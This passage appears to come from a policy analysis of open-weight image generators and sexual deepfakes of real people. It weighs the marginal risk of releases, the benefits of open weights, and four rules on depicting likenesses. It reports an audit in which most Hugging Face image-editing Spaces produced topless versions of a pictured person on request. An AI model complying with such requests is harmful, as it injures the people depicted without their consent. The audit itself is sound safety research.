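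Casual and determined users are hard to separate, because determined users also work for others. The most prolific producer that Cui and colleagues identified posted 780 sexual fakes in 41 days, about 19 a day. Active producers also taught newcomers. The equipment is ordinary, since a model such as SDXL needs only eight gigabytes of graphics memory.

People without their own equipment can use Hugging Face's "Spaces", web pages where visitors can run a model in their browser. For *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), AI Forensics uploaded an AI-generated picture of a person to the nine most prominent image-editing models there and asked for a topless version, and seven produced one. Only 3% of the Spaces the group audited showed any sign of checking the finished pictures.

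This weakens the claim that open-weight models are too difficult for casual users, but limits can still help because a Space runs on a server, whose operator can refuse requests. AI Forensics later built a prototype that automatically finds Spaces able to make such pictures. Hugging Face's executives had written that, for deepfake pornography, "responsibility lies with society as a whole", according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. But companies run those servers, and if each one waits for the others to act, limits will be as futile as their opponents claim.

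### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

A developer about to publish weights has to judge the marginal risk, or added harm, of the release. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes six steps for assessing it. The paper reviewed seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had left steps out. The middle column below summarises the paper's analysis of sexual fakes. The right-hand column applies the same steps to a forged arrest photograph, which the paper did not analyse.

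| Step | Sexual fake | Forged arrest photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Individuals and online groups who target acquaintances or public figures | Political operatives, pranksters, accounts that earn money from views |
| Risk without open weights | Photoshop and face-swapping; one Telegram bot made over 100,000 images | Photoshop; hosted generators that allow public figures |
| Defences without open weights | Platforms can remove known images | Denials, journalists, defamation law |
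| Evidence of added risk | Strong: non-experts can use models tuned to one person | Weak: some hosted services make similar pictures |
| Ease of new defences | Nobody can recall the models, but sharing sites can remove tuned versions | Labels and watermarks, which a home user can leave out |
| Uncertainty | Old models and private channels remain | How many viewers believe the picture and act on it |

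Kapoor and colleagues conclude that open models pose "considerable marginal risk" when used to make sexual fakes. The added risk looks smaller for the arrest photograph, at least while services such as Grok and Gemini readily depict politicians.

Both results depend on what one compares the release with. Open face-swapping programs have existed since 2017 and support nearly 200 nudifying tools that beginners can use within minutes, according to *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025). Stable Diffusion was a smaller advance over those programs than over Photoshop. But the older fakes were often noticeably false, and Kamachee and colleagues describe the tools before 2022 as slow, inconsistent or hard to use. Better realism matters more for some victims than for others. It greatly increases the danger for someone whose employer might believe the picture, but adds little to the humiliation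 of someone whose classmates all know it is fake.

A developer releasing a model today can choose a more convenient baseline, the open-weight models already in circulation, which makes almost any new release look nearly harmless. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" problem, because small additions can accumulate into a large risk that nobody would have accepted all at once. If ten successive releases each raised the amount of harm by 10%, the total would be 2.6 times the original level. The report proposes fixing a tolerable level of risk first and comparing every release with that.

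Another disagreement is over whether to compare models by what they can do or by what an abuser can get from them. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends lighter measures for open models that are much less capable than the best closed ones. This makes sense if the closed models are equally available for misuse, but for fake nudes they usually aren't, because the best hosted generators refuse most such requests. A weaker model that complies is more useful to an abuser than a stronger one that refuses, so the right baseline is the best picture the abuser could already get.

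Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a hosted model is safe and want analysts to examine how well its safeguards work. An open-weight release looks much more dangerous compared with ChatGPT than with Grok as it was in early January 2026. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* also warns that a comparison on release day can't show how much harm will follow, because later training can remove a model's protections.

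Even with a perfect estimate of marginal risk, a developer deciding whether to publish a model would still have to weigh the added harm against the benefits of the release. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework has no way to do this.

### What open weights offer

The benefit to research is the easiest to demonstrate. Scientists need the weights to study how a model represents a face or to test whether they can erase a face from it, and they need the same model to remain available so that others can repeat the work. Providers retire hosted models, as OpenAI's retirement schedule for its image generators shows. But to trace a bias to its source, researchers also need the training data, which developers of open-weight models often don't release.

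Running an image generator locally protects privacy because photographs never have to leave the user's computer. A hospital can keep its patients' pictures on its own machines, and a couple can make erotic pictures of themselves without sending their photographs to a company. Kamachee and colleagues accept that adults may have consensual uses for sexual image generation, and that these uses require much the same model capabilities as abuse.

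Open weights also save money. Training the first version of Stable Diffusion took about 150,000 processor-hours. That would cost about $270,000, excluding salaries and failed attempts, at the early-2024 cloud price of $1.80 an hour that Kapoor and colleagues use. A small studio that downloads the model pays none of that and can adapt it to its own style. Open weights may increase competition too, although the market for AI chips remains highly concentrated.

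Users' independence from the developer matters most to the dispute over real people. Kapoor and colleagues point out that the developer of a closed model decides alone what is acceptable, whereas users of an open model can set different limits. Open models therefore address Jang's worry about arbiters more fully than OpenAI's own policy does. A satirist using one can keep working if a company tightens its rules or comes under government pressure. Someone who wants to make a fake nude image of a colleague has the same freedom, and the person pictured has no say in either case.

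Most of these benefits don't depend on a model being able to make sexual pictures of real people. A studio, a hospital or a museum would lose very little if a developer filtered nudity from the training data. The couple making pictures of themselves would lose something, though they could train the model further. The case for open weights is therefore a strong argument against banning their release, but a weak one against requiring developers to filter the training data and test the model first.

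Preventing a model from reproducing real people's faces without blocking legitimate uses is harder, because a model that can preserve a customer's face can preserve anyone's. Qiwei and colleagues want developers to restrict access to the models that best reproduce a person from a few photographs, perhaps by offering them only to researchers. This would keep much of the benefit to science but lose most of the savings and independence. People could also keep using the capable models they already have.

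### Six pictures under four sets of rules

The table compares four approaches on six requests, assuming that each works as intended. The identity block covers a list of public figures, living and dead, and has no other rules. The context rule forbids sexual and deceptive scenes and lets public figures opt out. The opt-in rule requires every identifiable person to agree. The last column covers only what the generator does, and the law may still punish the user.

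| Picture | Identity block | Context rule with opt-out | Opt-in | Unrestricted open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A president rowing a bathtub across the Atlantic | Blocks too much | About right, unless he opts out | Blocks too much: he gets a veto | About right |
| Sojourner Truth giving her 1851 speech in Akron, for a museum | Blocks too much | About right, with a label | Blocks too much: she can't agree | About right, with a label |
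| A realistic arrest of a senator that never happened | About right if she is listed | Blocks too little if the filter misjudges the purpose | About right | Blocks too little |
| A sexual image of a woman who hasn't agreed | Blocks too little: misses private people | About right | About right | Blocks too little |
| A private person apparently drunk at a party | Blocks too little | Blocks too little: the scene looks harmless | Protects the person, but blocks too many ordinary party pictures | Blocks too little |
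| A dead film star advertising coffee | About right if listed | Blocks too little until the estate objects | About right if the estate can decide | Blocks too little |

A context rule has trouble with the arrest picture because a forger and a satirist may ask for the same image. A company could refuse all photorealistic arrests of living people and offer a drawing instead, as tong-118 proposes for art. Satirists would lose some force, but most of their jokes would still work. An identity block avoids this problem, but it would probably miss someone as little known as a school board candidate.

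An opt-in rule has an advantage over a complete ban on sexual content because it could let an adult make sexual images of herself. The company would have to confirm her identity and her agreement to each picture. If it couldn't, a complete ban would be safer.

In the party picture, a filter would detect only a smiling woman with a glass, though her manager might believe she was drunk. Asking for her consent first would solve the problem, but requiring consent for every edit is impractical. People also edit group photographs for harmless reasons, such as brightening a dark room or removing a stranger from the background. If each of eight guests has a 90% chance of answering and agreeing, all eight will do so only 43% of the time. A company could require consent only for edits that change what a person seems to be doing, so most ordinary edits would not need it.

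The museum and the coffee company both want to depict someone who has died, so a rule that exempts the dead would allow both. Protecting people's likenesses for 50 years after death, as in Denmark's proposal, would separate the two cases. Anyone could depict Sojourner Truth, who died in 1883, while the family of a film star who died in 2000 could refuse the advertisement until 2050. But the family of a dictator who died in 1990 could keep him out of a museum's reconstruction until 2040, so the rule would also need an exception for history.
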